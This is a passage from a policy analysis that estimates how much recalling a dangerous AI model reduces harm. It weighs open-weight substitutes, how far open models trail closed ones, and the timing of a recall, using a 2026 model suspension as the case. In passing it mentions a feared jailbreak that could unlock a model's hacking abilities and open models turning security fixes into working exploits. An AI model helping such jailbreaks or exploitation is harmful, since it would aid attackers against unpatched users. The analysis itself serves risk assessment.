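A recall also achieves less if people can do the same harm with a different model. A simple adjustment is

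reduction in danger = W × (1 − s)

Here W is the share of dangerous use that the recall ends, and s is the fraction of that use that moves to an equally capable substitute. If W is 43% and half of that use moves, dangerous use falls by about 21%. If all of it moves, dangerous use doesn't fall, even if the recall removes every copy of the original.

The Fable 5 suspension may have come close to that last case. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software vulnerabilities. The report also demonstrated how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. All of these models stayed available during the suspension. The government could perhaps have ordered American companies to withdraw their models, but it could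 not have recalled the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and it covers only part of the government's concern. Officials feared that the jailbreak could unlock the much greater hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which no open-weight model matched in June. The order may therefore have done almost nothing about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but still protected against a more serious jailbreak, if one existed.

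Z.AI released a new substitute, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, in June, during the suspension. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes admirers comparing it with Opus 4.8 while the administration was still debating what to do about Fable 5. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but weaker than Opus 4.8 and significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

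Price is unlikely to stop anyone from switching. AISI paid about $85 for each long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Substitute models weaken a recall only when the danger comes from a capability, which the substitutes may share. If a model flatters its users or gives bad medical advice, the recall is meant to move them to a model without that fault.

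### How long a recall would matter

If no equal substitute exists yet, a recall gains time until one appears. Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, usually by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and the research group Epoch AI use broad indexes of ability. Mozilla's estimate uses the length of the tasks models can complete. AISI tests only hacking, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks.

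| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

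The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or not. The gap can also vary widely between skills. NIST, the American standards institute, found that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the open-weight Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. A government that recalls a model over one ability should therefore look at the gap for that ability.

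Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, now provide a direct test of these estimates. On 4 November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscored Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model was also about as good as Mythos 5 in three new simulated attacks. Even if the government had never lifted its order, anyone could have downloaded a model of roughly similar ability less than five months after the two Anthropic models came out.

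A recall gains less time if it comes late. Roughly,

time gained = gap between closed and open models − age of the model when recalled

If open models trail closed ones by five months, recalling a closed model three days after release keeps its abilities out of people's hands for almost five months, while recalling it after four months does so for one. A model that has been out for a year probably has an open equivalent already. For example, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores well above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, so retiring GPT-4o in February 2026 could hardly have kept any ability out of people's hands.

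Many people can't run a strong open model when it first comes out. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best AI performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. A recall may therefore delay well-equipped groups by a few months and people with only a home computer by somewhat longer.

AISI regards the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A few extra months would let browser makers send out updates faster and let some companies patch their servers. But judging by the Heartbleed figures, many companies would probably still not have patched by the end of that time. The Next Web's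 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who similarly says that ransomware gangs can change their tactics within a week, faster than hospitals can adapt.

### What changes the result most

The next table changes one input at a time in the earlier example.

| Change | All use ended | Dangerous use ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 43% |
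| Hosting companies' compliance falls from 0.95 to 0.6 | 87% | 33% |
| Reach among self-run copies doubles to 0.6 | 92% | 50% |
| 10 points of use move from the maker to self-run copies | 82% | 34% |
| Half of self-run use moves to hosting companies | 94% | 65% |

How use is divided among the routes has the largest effect on the share of dangerous use that the recall ends. Doubling the recall's reach among people who run their own copies would take a great deal of work and add only 7 points to that share, while moving half of their use to hosting companies would add 22. A developer or government can influence this division more easily before release than afterwards, by deciding whether to publish the weights at all. The cooperation of hosting companies has the next largest effect, and governments could secure much of it in advance through contracts and law.

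If a dangerous ability has a substitute, that can matter more than everything in the table, because improving reach or compliance makes almost no difference when s is close to 1.

Gun buybacks and consumer product recalls are a poor guide to some of these inputs. An attacker wants the ability that led to the recall, so better notices won't help as they might with the owner of a faulty heater. Gun owners are a closer match because they want to keep their guns, but those who took part in New Zealand's buyback were mostly licensed. Compliance among the most dangerous holders of a model could be far below any rate in the table of ranges.

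The comparisons are too pessimistic in another way, because old AI models lose much of their importance as better ones appear. People still have copies of the LLaMA weights that leaked in 2023, but an attacker would gain little from them now that much stronger models are free to download. By contrast, a rifle that an owner kept in 1996 can kill as many people today as it could then, so the number left after a buyback matters for decades.
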